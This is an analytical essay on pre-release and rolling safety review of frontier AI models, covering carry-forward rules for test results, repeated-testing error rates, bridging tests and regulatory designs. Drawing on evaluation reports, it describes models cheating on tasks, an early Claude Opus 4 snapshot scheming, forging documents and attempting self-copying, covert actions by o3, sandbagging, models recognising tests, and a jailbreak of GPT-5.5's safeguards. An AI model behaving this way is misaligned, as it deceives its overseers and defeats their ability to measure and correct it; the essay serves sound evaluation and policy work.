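If testers find a dangerous capability early, the released model will probably have it too. Further training normally adds capabilities, and a determined user may get past any refusals it adds. Failing to find a capability early is much weaker evidence about the released model, because the model may learn it later, or may already have it without the test revealing it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) calls its own capability results a lower bound because better prompts, longer runs or further training could bring out more.

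SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests AI models for biological risks, asked two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to design genetic sequences that would get past the screening systems of companies that sell synthetic DNA. According to its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the version that OpenAI planned to release refused outright. A version without trained refusals got the highest score SecureBio had seen on the task, though its method would be inconvenient in practice. Testers with only the first version would have recorded no success and could easily have missed the capability.

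Early alarms can be wrong too, for instance because a model has cheated. METR (2026) found that its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol's ability at software tasks depended heavily on how it detected and counted cheating. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had run with the same agent software. Still, a false alarm usually leads to some extra testing, which is less harmful than putting a dangerous model into use because of false reassurance.

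All this applies to capabilities. Harmful tendencies, however, can grow or shrink during training, so neither a reassuring nor a worrying result on an unfinished model is certain to hold for the released one.

### A rule for carrying a reassuring result forward

Testers can keep a reassuring result if the gap between the snapshot's score and the danger threshold is wide enough to absorb the growth they expect before release. As a rule of thumb, they keep it only if

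*U* × *g* < *T*

where *U* is the upper confidence limit of the snapshot's score, *g* is the largest growth they expect before release, as a multiple, and *T* is the danger threshold.

Suppose the score is a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In this invented example, a snapshot has a time horizon of 8 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 12. The testers expect it to double at most before release, and they have set the danger threshold at 40 hours. So *U* is 12, *g* is 2 and *T* is 40:

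12 × 2 = 24 < 40

They can keep the result. They use 12 hours and not 8 because their best estimate may be too low.

Six weeks later, a new snapshot has a time horizon of 20 hours, with an upper limit of 30. The score has already grown by a factor of 2.5 and training isn't finished, so the assumption that it would at most double was wrong. The new snapshot is still under the threshold. But the first one left room for the score to grow 3.3 times (40 ÷ 12), and this one leaves room for only 1.3 times (40 ÷ 30). If the testers now expect further growth of up to 1.5 times, they get

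30 × 1.5 = 45 > 40

and have to withdraw the reassuring finding. They could test again closer to release, or run more tasks to narrow the confidence interval. The developer could also prepare safeguards as if the model had crossed the threshold.

The rule works only for measures that can sensibly be multiplied, such as hours. Doubling a score of 60% would give 120%, which is impossible. For percentages, testers could multiply the odds instead. A score of 60% is odds of 1.5 to 1, and doubling those odds gives 3 to 1, or 75%.

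The hardest number to defend is *g*. Testers could base it on the developer's earlier training runs, or on score predictions like those in *Certified Safe*, but it has to cover everything that could raise the score before release. If more training might raise the score by 50% and better tools by another 40%, *g* is 1.5 × 1.4 = 2.1. *U* can also be hard to determine. For a model that cheats as much as GPT-5.6 Sol, testers would need to decide beforehand whether to count successes obtained by cheating, and the cautious choice is whichever gives the higher limit.

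Anthropic has used a simpler rule. Its *System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that company policy did not require a new full assessment of Claude Opus 4.1, because the model had changed too little since Opus 4 to reach either of the policy's triggers, one based on effective compute and the other on months of accumulated improvements. The company ran automated tests anyway. This rule is easier to apply because it limits how much the model may change and does not require forecasting the score. But it does not depend on how close the earlier model was to the threshold, and a model just below a threshold could cross it after a small change.

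A written argument about risk needs similar limits. Anthropic's (2025) pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 set out the conditions under which its conclusions would also cover later models. Opus 4.1 met them, but Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not. The report covers evidence up to 20 August 2025, and Anthropic finalised the text on 26 October. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 between those dates, so the report's reassuring conclusion did not cover one of the company's newest models when the text was final.

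### How far capabilities move

A model can become more capable without further training. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro are the same underlying model, but the Pro version spends more computing power on each question by working on it in parallel. OpenAI tested both on practical knowledge that someone would need to make a biological weapon. The experts' consensus score was 80%, GPT-5.5 scored below that, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 81.67%. On a test of general biochemistry, GPT-5.5 scored 32.3%, which was 1.4 percentage points more than its predecessor. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 39.3%, so the extra computing power raised the score about five times as much as the change of model did.

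The UK's AI Security Institute had a similar experience when it tested GPT-5.5's hacking skills. It allowed the model up to 50 million tokens (fragments of words) for each attempt at a short task and 100 million for each simulated attack on a network, and performance was still improving at those limits. A confidence interval covers only chance variation under the conditions of the test, so testers would have to allow in *g* for an attacker with a larger budget.

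SecureBio's test of GPT-5.5 shows how differences between versions can complicate a careful assessment. From 2 to 9 April 2026, SecureBio had access to two pre-release snapshots with OpenAI's filters for biological content turned off. It ran four sets of questions on the later snapshot only. Three of its experts also spent about 22 hours questioning both snapshots to test the models' knowledge and refusals.

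| Test | Subject | Later snapshot's score | Compared with other models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Practical virology | 52.0% | Highest SecureBio had recorded |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Common laboratory methods | 56.2% | Behind only Claude Opus 4, which refused over half the questions |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Work with especially dangerous viruses | 64.7% | Behind only Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4, which refused many more questions |
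| World Class Bio | Rare expert knowledge | 53.2% | Behind three earlier OpenAI models |

The snapshot outperformed nearly all the human experts who had taken the tests. In conversation, both snapshots usually gave general answers to dangerous questions, although harmless-sounding wording sometimes weakened their refusals. SecureBio also gave the later snapshot practical tasks, such as designing proteins with specialised software, but the snapshot refused so often that the results were hard to interpret.

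In its system card, published on 23 April, OpenAI wrote that the snapshots "differ slightly from the deployed model" and that SecureBio planned to rerun the tests on the released version. The difference may have been more than slight. SecureBio later reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68% on World Class Bio, about nine points above GPT-5.5. That implies a score of about 59% for GPT-5.5, compared with 53.2% for the April snapshot. The released model may have been better, or SecureBio may have run it with different settings. Refusals could explain only part of the gap, because the snapshot refused 4.9% of the questions, and excluding those would raise its score to 56% at most.

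The six-point gap changes the comparison with GPT-5.4, which scored 57.2% on the questions it answered. The April result suggested that GPT-5.5 had slightly less knowledge of this area than GPT-5.4, while the later figure suggests that it had slightly more. A gap of this size would not matter if both scores were far from a danger threshold.

### What happened to Claude Opus 4

Apollo Research ran the same seven tasks on an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 and on the released model. In each task, the model could gain an advantage by scheming. In one, a replacement model is about to take over, and the model being tested has a chance to copy itself onto the new server. In the strongly prompted setting, the testers told the model that it must achieve its goal at all costs and that "nothing else matters". In the weakly prompted setting, they gave it a goal without this emphasis or, in one task,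 no goal.

Anthropic published the findings on the early snapshot in its system card for Claude 4. The snapshot used strategic deception more than any other frontier model Apollo had studied. It forged legal documents, tried to write self-spreading programs and left hidden notes for future versions of itself, though Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed. Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy the snapshot, even inside the company.

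Anthropic had seen much the same in its own tests. It thought this was mainly because the snapshot was far too willing to follow harmful instructions in its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. Early versions would readily plan terrorist attacks if the prompt told them to. Anthropic found that it had accidentally left a relevant dataset out of the training, so it restored the dataset and made several other rounds of changes. When it released the model on 22 May 2025, it had no results from Apollo's tests on the final version. It said the model now behaved roughly like others already in use, judging from similar scenarios it had tried.

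Apollo Research's *More Capable Models Are Better At In-Context Scheming* (2025), published four weeks later, only partly supports this. With weak prompting, the released model schemed about half as often as the early snapshot, a statistically significant drop. It did better on five tasks and worse on one. With strong prompting, it did better on four tasks and worse on three, and the overall rate did not change significantly. Even the reduced rate was higher than every Claude Sonnet model's in the comparison.

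The two documents together show which early findings lasted:

| Behaviour | Early snapshots | Released model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Following harmful instructions | Readily planned terrorist attacks when told to | About as cautious as earlier Claude models |
| Stating its own goals | A wide range, some of them malicious | Usually only harmless ones |
| Scheming with weak prompting | Some scheming in almost every task | About half the early rate |
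| Scheming with strong prompting | More than any model Apollo had tested until then | No significant change |
| Continuing an escape attempt that seemed to be under way | Present | Still largely present |

The pattern broadly matches what Anthropic worked on. It made several rounds of changes to reduce obedience to harmful instructions, and that problem largely went away. It began to address the escape attempts only very late in training, and they largely remained. A log of the developer's fixes would therefore help testers guess which early findings are out of date. Testers would still need to repeat the tests, since few people could have predicted that scheming would fall in one setting and not the other.

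Apollo was later unsure whether its recommendation had been appropriate or overly cautious, partly because it did not know how Anthropic had trained the snapshot or what safeguards the company planned to add. It would now recommend finding out where the scheming came from and doing more safety training before deployment. This seems a better form for any provisional finding on a tendency, because it applies to the snapshot and sets out the next steps without predicting how the finished model will behave.

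Apollo Research also acknowledges that its tasks mix a model's ability to scheme with its inclination to do so. A later snapshot could score higher because it is more capable, or lower because it is less inclined to scheme. These effects could cancel out, so testers can't conclude from an unchanged score that the model hasn't changed.

### Models that recognise tests

A fall in bad behaviour between two snapshots is good news only if it would also occur outside the test. Researchers edited the reasoning that OpenAI's o3 model writes before it acts. Removing passages in which the model considered that it might be in a test raised the rate of covert actions, such as hiding information from a user, from 13.2% to 24.2%. Inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) uses these results to argue that evaluators should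 assume models always recognise tests to some extent.

The removal experiment almost doubled the rate of bad behaviour. If one snapshot never suspected a test and the next often did, testers might see the rate fall by nearly half although the model had become no safer. The improvement in Claude Opus 4 was about that large. Suspicion of being tested probably doesn't explain it, because Apollo found that models mentioned being in a test and acted on it in less than 1% of cases. However, the check was superficial and covered only what the models wrote down.

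Models may also recognise tests without saying so. Anthropic looked for signs of this in Claude Mythos Preview with tools that read a model's internal activity. It found unspoken recognition in 6.5% of cases, while the model stated its recognition in 0.8%. Most testers do not get the deeper access needed to make such comparisons.

Models seem to be recognising tests more often. Apollo Research found moderate or stronger signs of this in 22.1% of its samples from GPT-5.5, compared with 17.3% for a pre-release snapshot of GPT-5.4 and 11.7% for one of GPT-5.3 Codex. *Scheming research*, Apollo's list of its assessments, reports that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate so far, in May 2026. The list also includes a July 2026 finding that the reinforcement learning used on commercial models makes them more inclined to do whatever they think their grader rewards. A model that recognises tests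 and tries to score well would tend to behave well in them, and both traits could strengthen during post-training.

This can distort capability tests as well. In 2025 a snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 deliberately underperformed, or sandbagged, in some of Apollo's tests. If a model does this, its true ability can be above *U*, and the carry-forward rule then fails regardless of growth. GPT-5.5 did not sandbag in Apollo's tests even when it had a reason to. But in one of them, 52% of samples contained signs that it recognised the test when it had such a reason, compared with none when it didn't. It may have performed honestly because it recognised the test.

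Testers should measure test recognition on every snapshot, alongside the behaviour they care about. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) did this in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, which tested four models, including a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5. They gave the models work as research assistants inside an AI company and looked for sabotage of safety research. They also examined how inclined the models were to distinguish tests from real use and how well they could do it. Measuring these separately is useful for snapshots, because a model that can tell the difference but rarely tries to might start trying after more training.

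### What repeated testing does to the error rate

Rolling review means testing more often, so chance produces more misleading results. Suppose a test wrongly raises an alarm about a harmless model 5% of the time. The probability that ten independent tests all avoid a false alarm is 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times, so the probability of at least one is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

or about 40%. Tests on snapshots from the same run won't be fully independent, because similar models tend to make similar mistakes, so the real figure would probably be somewhat lower.

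Repeated testing can also work in the developer's favour. If a dangerous model has a 5% chance of passing each test by luck and the developer needs only one pass, ten attempts give it a 40% chance of getting through. The rules for combining results therefore matter as much as the tests. Repetition is dangerous if one pass is enough, but mainly wastes time if any alarm leads to further investigation.

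Testers can reduce false alarms by making each test stricter. With a false-alarm rate of 0.5% per test, ten tests have only about a 5% chance of producing one. But stricter tests also miss more real dangers. Alternatively, testers can confirm each alarm with a fresh test. If each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, both will raise a false alarm only 0.25% of the time. But if each test detects a real danger 80% of the time, both will detect it only 64% of the time. When a missed danger could be catastrophic, it is probably better to accept some false alarms and set aside time to investigate them.

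Testers and an AI developer could also agree in advance which snapshots to test, how many runs to use, what counts as an alarm and when to stop, much as Pfizer set the timing of its analyses beforehand. Neither side could then keep testing until it got the answer it wanted, or move the threshold after seeing the score. They could also calculate the overall chance of a false alarm.

Such rules can't make up for a poor test, a wrong estimate of growth or a model that detects it is being tested. They also work less well for snapshots than for vaccines, because each snapshot is a different model. If nine snapshots fail a safety test and the tenth passes, the pass may be luck or the developer may have fixed the problem, and only further tests on the tenth can show which.

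Repeated testing also gives a developer more chances to train its model to pass. While developing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic experimented with a few dozen training exercises created with the same tools it used for its automated behaviour audits. It was confident that this had not affected the audits, because there were so few exercises, they hardly changed the model's behaviour, and the audit tool generates new scenarios each time. That seems right at this scale. But a developer that receives detailed results on ten batches will learn a lot about what the testers look for, even if it never intends to train on their tests. External testers should probably keep some tests back for the final version.

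### Who chooses the snapshot

The choice of snapshot can bias the results even if every test is sound. Suppose a developer has ten equally capable snapshots and measures each one's score with a standard deviation of about 3 points. If it reports only the lowest score, that score will be about 4.6 points too low on average. This error disappears if outsiders run a new test on the same snapshot, because they are unlikely to have the same bad luck. But if the snapshots really differ and the developer hands over the weakest, outsiders will accurately measure an unrepresentative model.

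Developers needn't intend any of this. They may give testers whatever version is stable that day. The bias can also make a model look worse than the final one, as it did when Apollo received a snapshot of Claude Opus 4 that lacked part of its training. The blogger miclchen warns in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* that testers' snapshots could differ meaningfully from the released models. For example, METR tested an earlier snapshot of GPT-4.5, and the AI Security Institute tested an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

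SecureBio received several snapshots of GPT-5.6 Sol. For simplicity, it published results for the one OpenAI had presented as representative of the launch version, and for the same snapshot without refusals. This was sensible, since readers mainly want to know about the released model, but SecureBio had to rely on OpenAI to identify the representative snapshot.

An agreed schedule would remove most of the developer's discretion. Testers could receive a snapshot after each quarter of the planned training, or pick one at random from a period. They would also need continued access to old snapshots. Charnock and colleagues argue that stable access to the same model lets outsiders repeat a test and makes it harder for developers to disclose only their best runs. In a rolling review, it would also let testers compare old and new snapshots directly.

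### Bridging tests

Regulators of biological medicines often face a milder form of this problem. Living cells make many of these medicines, and a change of equipment, scale or ingredients can subtly alter the product. After such a change, regulators ask for a comparability study rather than automatically requiring new trials. The company compares the product before and after the change, starting with laboratory measurements of its structure, purity and strength, and has to show that any differences are unlikely to affect safety or effectiveness. If the laboratory work can't settle this, the company may have to do further studies in animals or people. EMA relied on such laboratory comparisons when BioNTech changed its manufacturing process.

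A similar bridging test for an AI model would check whether a finding from an earlier snapshot still holds for a newer version. The developer would first list any changes since the snapshot in training data, amount of training, tools, standing instructions and safeguards. Testers would then run a short selection of the earlier tests on both versions under the same conditions. If the results differed by less than a margin agreed beforehand, the earlier finding would stand. If not, testers would repeat the full assessment.

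The margin matters because a difference that isn't statistically significant can still be large. Suppose the old snapshot succeeds in 30 of 100 runs and the new one in 34 of 100. The difference is not significant, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −9 to +17 percentage points. If testers had agreed to tolerate a rise of up to 10 points, they could not keep the old finding, because the data are compatible with a rise of 17. With 1,000 runs each at the same success rates, the interval would be roughly 0 to 8 points, and they could keep it. A bridging test can therefore cover few topics, but it needs enough runs on each.

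Repeat testing should concentrate on scores that were already close to a threshold and on behaviour that the developer has tried to change. For Claude Opus 4, that would have meant repeating the tests on harmful instructions and scheming after Anthropic restored the missing dataset. Testers should add a random selection of other tests, because training to fix one problem can cause another. They should also compare how often the unfinished and released versions detect that they are being tested. Otherwise, they might think behaviour has improved when the model has only become better at detecting tests.

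OpenAI did something similar with GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a version of GPT-5.5 that it had trained further for biological research. It retested the model's biological abilities and also reported on its cybersecurity skills. It published no new results for other areas because it said the two models had comparable abilities and received the same safety training. This is a reasonable way to divide the work, but a vaccine company would need evidence that its new process made the same product. A bridging test would likewise check whether the two models are comparable by repeating at least a sample of the old tests.

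Safeguards need bridging tests too, and the tester has to receive the right version. The AI Security Institute's experts took six hours to develop an attack that got past GPT-5.5's safeguards on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. The version the institute received had a configuration problem, so it could not confirm that the final safeguards worked and was left with only its outdated finding.

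Bridging tests are still needed after a model is released. In August 2026, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol under the same name, while the July version stayed in use in its Codex and Work products, so anyone citing a test result for "GPT-5.6 Sol" now has to specify the month of the version tested. OpenAI assessed the August version separately, placed it in the "High" category for both biological and cybersecurity risk, and applied the same safeguards as before.

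## Who would review the batches, and with what powers

EMA and the FDA could ask for vaccine data early partly because no company could sell a vaccine without their permission. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call this approval regulation, in which the regulator makes a company test its product and uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead. They list the conditions that let it work for medicines and doubt that frontier AI meets them yet.

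### The conditions for drug-style approval

A regulator has to define the product it is reviewing. A medicine is usually a molecule, and regulators can pool data from thousands of patients because they all took the same one. An AI model's risk can change when someone trains it a little further or connects it to new software, and it is unclear when the result counts as a new product. Rolling review makes the product harder to define because reviewers see a series of snapshots, some of which the developer abandons. A regulator could perhaps treat the whole training run as the product and each snapshot as a stage.

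The companies are easier to identify, because only a handful can afford to train frontier models. Reviewers could stay in regular contact with all of them. This may change if cheaper training methods bring in smaller organisations that are less able to keep up with the reporting.

Measuring the risk is the weakest point. Drug reviewers know from long experience that a medicine may damage the liver, and have established ways to measure how often it does. Some of the worst harms from AI have never happened, so nobody can estimate their frequency from past cases. Carpenter and Ezell compare simulated attacks on AI models with the stress tests that preceded the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Rolling review would let reviewers run tests more often, but repeating a test doesn't make it cover a danger nobody has thought of. At best, reviewers might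 notice odd behaviour during training and design a new test for it.

Rolling review would help most by making testing more visible. A drug regulator sees trials and their results on roughly the same schedule as the company, though in less detail. An AI developer can test a model privately and report only some of the results. If the developer and the reviewer agree beforehand which snapshots to test, a missing result is obvious. Large training runs are also hard to hide completely, because data centre operators may be able to see how much computing power a customer is using.

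The regulator must also be able to enforce its veto. In medicine, insurers help by generally paying only for listed products from licensed providers. AI has little comparable support, and a developer could move its work to a country with weaker rules. Carpenter and Ezell consider enforcement and the lack of established risk indicators the greatest obstacles, but do not consider them permanent. American drug law began in 1906 with a power to remove medicines from the market, and review before sale came only in the 1930s.

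### Why a veto brings evidence in early

A vaccine company can't sell its product until the regulator approves it, so it wants as little work as possible left when the trial ends. If it sends an incomplete batch, the assessors' questions will take time later. It usually has other products in development, and a good reputation with the regulator can make future approvals faster and more likely.

Companies have less reason to hurry once they have approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, the companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies.

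An AI developer that gives testers access voluntarily has little to gain from doing so early. It can release the model whether or not they have finished, and extra weeks give them more chances to find something awkward. A fixed review period doesn't give the developer a reason to start early either. Suppose a review takes 60 days of work. If the developer must wait for the reviewers to finish, sending them enough evidence during training to complete 40 days of that work cuts the wait from 60 days to 20. If it may release after 30 days regardless, submitting early doesn't shorten the wait, and submitting late means the reviewers finish only half their work.

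The FDA avoids this problem in rolling submissions of licence applications by counting its deadline only from the day the application is complete. An AI regulator could do the same.

A veto might also lead a developer to hide an alarming snapshot for fear that reviewers would hold it against the finished model. Reviewers could promise to judge the release on the final evidence, and penalise developers for hiding a bad result but not for reporting one.

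### What the US government can ask for

In May, Hassett had suggested requiring developers to prove their models safe. The executive order of 2 June 2026 instead called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), an analysis in the legal publication Lawfare, nevertheless calls the result licensing in practice. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models, and OpenAI later limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

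The administration had a framework by August but did not publish it. In early November, officials were still refusing to disclose information about it, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) complains in its August 2026 blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, that the administration is preventing releases "based on unspecified criteria".

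Developers therefore know that the government may stop them, but outsiders can't tell what evidence would satisfy it. The FDA, by contrast, published its standard for vaccines before Pfizer's large trial began. Since the government's access starts at most 30 days before release, its review is much closer to complete-file review than to rolling review.

On 3 December, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before they have a standard to audit against. They could still help a rolling review, for example by checking that testers received the snapshots the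 developer had promised them. But the underlying agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, is voluntary.

### The outsiders already at work

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, assessed whole companies instead of single models. The companies were OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*. They gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public information it could disclose in the public report. METR intends to repeat the exercise periodically, whether or not a company is about to release something.

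Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six METR staff now work inside the company. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised in September that embedded evaluators would help assess both the finished models and how the company trains them, and had compared the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. This is about as close to rolling review as any developer's stated plans have come. Anthropic cannot veto what METR's team publishes, as Boero (2026) noted in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require some redactions.

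Those redactions can be extensive. From August to October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. They held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR reported that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for those conclusions. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing but have to trust METR's judgement of it.

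OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* divides the work among four organisations, which publish independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

| Reviewer | Access | Publication | Redactions and limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR, Frontier Risk Report | Top internal models at four companies, with raw reasoning | Public report, plus a private one for each company | Companies approved any non-public information |
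| METR at Anthropic | Like an employee's, for six staff | No company veto | Anthropic can require some redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected snapshots, training data, monitoring systems and records of corrections | Two reports | No redaction just because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | Snapshots, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Own findings | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
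| Transluce at OpenAI | A few models, including at least one for internal use only; behaviour tests and safety case documents | One report | Nothing on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models | Findings as the work proceeds | OpenAI can redact confidential information |

None of these reviewers can stop a training run or a release. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has perhaps the clearest route to someone who might. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the committee will receive its unredacted findings.

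Apollo's assessment most resembles a rolling review. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to undermine the company's control over them. The team will look at training, safety tests and internal use, and OpenAI has agreed to provide records of how it intervened in training, much like the log of corrections Apollo had called for. But OpenAI hasn't tied the findings to a decision about any particular model, so they may come too late to influence one.

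Access to staff is another limit. Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. Mowshowitz reports that Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that interviews help outsiders find their blind spots, and complained that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. That may well happen, but a reviewer limited to approved employees may not learn which questions to ask.

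The restriction on Transluce matters even more for rolling review. If testers can't publish results on internal-only models, the public won't learn what they found in an unfinished model until the developer releases it, if it ever does.

### Two designs for a permanent reviewer

ARI wants standing government examiners. Anthropic (2026) proposed in June that developers be required to use independent evaluators and that a government agency act on the results.

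| | ARI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which developers | At least one training run of 10^26 operations, and $100 million spent on training in the past year | Models above 10^25 operations, and either $500 million in annual AI revenue or $1 billion in annual AI research spending |
| Who reviews | Federal examiners and testing teams, perhaps joined later by accredited private verifiers | At least one qualified independent evaluator |
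| When | Continuous oversight, with tests at critical points in development and use | Regular reviews of risk reports, which appear at least every six months |
| What they examine | Models and safety practices | Unredacted risk reports, the most capable models, and answers to questions |
| Who can impose penalties | The government | A government agency, possibly only through the courts |

In ARI's design, one federal team tests the models while another, based on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks, examines how the company works. They check whether a developer follows its own safety framework and whether the framework is good enough. Private verifiers could eventually help check whether developers follow their frameworks, but the government would never delegate judging the frameworks themselves. The examiners would be well placed to receive evidence in batches because they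 would already be at the company. But ARI would have to add a rule that lets work on a snapshot count towards the final decision.

Anthropic's evaluators would publish a review of the developer's latest risk report, including whether they disagreed with its conclusions and whether its redactions were appropriate. The public would therefore see more than it does under ARI's mostly confidential process. The timing is less suited to rolling review, because a developer could train and release a model between two reports. Anthropic accepts that the reports may need to become more frequent.

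Under Anthropic's proposal, it would also be a violation if an evaluator lacked the time or access to do the job. The agency could then fine the developer or block its releases until it corrected the problem. This would give developers a reason to let evaluators in early, even though the evaluators had no veto. However, one of the limits Anthropic suggests would stop the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk. The agency might therefore see a danger that the developer and the evaluator had both missed and be unable to use these powers. Anthropic has an interest in limiting its regulator, though this kind of limit also guards against political misuse.

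The computing thresholds differ by a factor of ten. As ARI acknowledges, only the largest training runs today reach 10^26 operations, so its rule might cover a developer but miss some of that developer's best models. ARI wants the regulator to eventually switch to a definition based on capabilities.

Staffing is the main obstacle to using government examiners. American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, according to Carpenter and Ezell, while METR has six people at Anthropic. ARI itself thinks the government probably couldn't examine every developer and every type of risk continuously. EMA struggled to staff its rolling reviews even though it could draw on regulators from 27 countries.

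I think it would be better for government examiners to decide whether a model may go ahead, because a developer can't end their access when it dislikes their findings. Independent testers could do much of the batch work under them. Anthropic's proposal would be quicker to start because it could use existing evaluators, and it allows for the government to take over some or all of their role later.

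### Reviewers who judge their own advice

When testers follow a training run for months, the developer will naturally ask them how to fix the problems they find. If the developer takes their advice, the testers later have to judge whether it worked, and may be reluctant to conclude that it didn't.

Goodfire's role at OpenAI already combines the two jobs. The company, which specialises in analysing the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work. METR has also done both jobs. It reported in November 2025 that it had given input on OpenAI's risk assessment of one model, gpt-oss-120b, and had carried out its own risk assessment of another, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

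Personal and commercial ties add to the problem. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that some of those employees work from the same research centre as METR. An accountant with equally close ties to a client might have to withdraw from the audit.

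Anthropic's other new partner, the consultancy Accenture, has a different conflict of interest. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Accenture earns money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI. That work could make it a better tester, but probably also gives it an interest in the models' success.

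Close ties have not stopped METR from publicly criticising Anthropic. In a review published in May 2026, METR concluded that a section of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its claim that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low (METR, 2026). This is only one case, and we can't see the criticisms that an evaluator decides not to make. Still, it suggests that the lack of power may be a bigger problem than the lack of candour, because Anthropic was free to disregard the review.

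The most direct way to stop reviewers from judging their own advice is to appoint a separate final panel whose members take no part in the earlier batches. They would read the provisional findings, question both sides and repeat a sample of the tests. This would add time. In the invented vaccine example at the start, rolling review saved three months, but if a new panel needed a month to read the file, the saving would fall to two. To shorten the delay, the panel could read provisional findings as they appear, if it stays out of discussions about how to fix the model, but the review would then need twice as many experts for much of the project.

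Those experts are scarce. METR also works with the UK's AI Security Institute and gives technical assistance to the EU's AI Office, so a government looking for a fresh panel might find that many of the best candidates had already been involved. It could recruit specialists from neighbouring fields, such as biosecurity or aviation safety, but they would need more time to learn about the model.

ARI would make both verifiers and government teams rotate, and would restrict their moves into jobs at the companies they examine. Rotation weakens personal loyalties, but a new team has to learn why the developer made its earlier decisions, so it would be better to change teams between models than during a training run. In the later phases of its plan, ARI would also have two reviewers examine each type of risk separately, with an inquiry if their results differ markedly. This could expose a lenient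 reviewer, but it duplicates much of the work, and both reviewers may miss the same problems.

Reviewers' financial dependence on developers is somewhat easier to address. Under ARI's plan, developers would pay private verifiers through a fund that the regulator controls, and no verifier could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer. Anthropic also suggests pooled funding. It worries that developers will choose the least demanding evaluator, so the government could rate evaluators and assign the good ones at random. Random assignment would sometimes give a developer a reviewer who doesn't know its systems, which is a drawback when the review has to keep pace with training.

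An easier precaution is for reviewers to describe a problem and the evidence they would need to see before closing it, but leave the developer to choose the remedy. EMA's major objections to BioNTech's manufacturing data worked roughly like this. The developer would sometimes waste time on a fix the reviewers could have warned it against. But the reviewers would have less of their own work to defend, especially if they kept a written record of any advice they did give.

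### Protecting training secrets

Under rolling review, outsiders would see more of a developer's secrets and hold them for longer. A vaccine company can usually patent its product, but a competitor that learned an AI developer's training methods could use them within weeks. Anyone who stole the model's weights could run it without the developer's safeguards. Carpenter and Ezell contrast this risk with that of abandoned drugs, which mostly sit on a shelf and pose little danger.

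Evidence can leak from a regulator, as it did when hackers took documents on BioNTech's vaccine from the EMA. That leak embarrassed the agency but did not let anyone make the vaccine at home. A leaked archive of model snapshots that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests would be much more dangerous.

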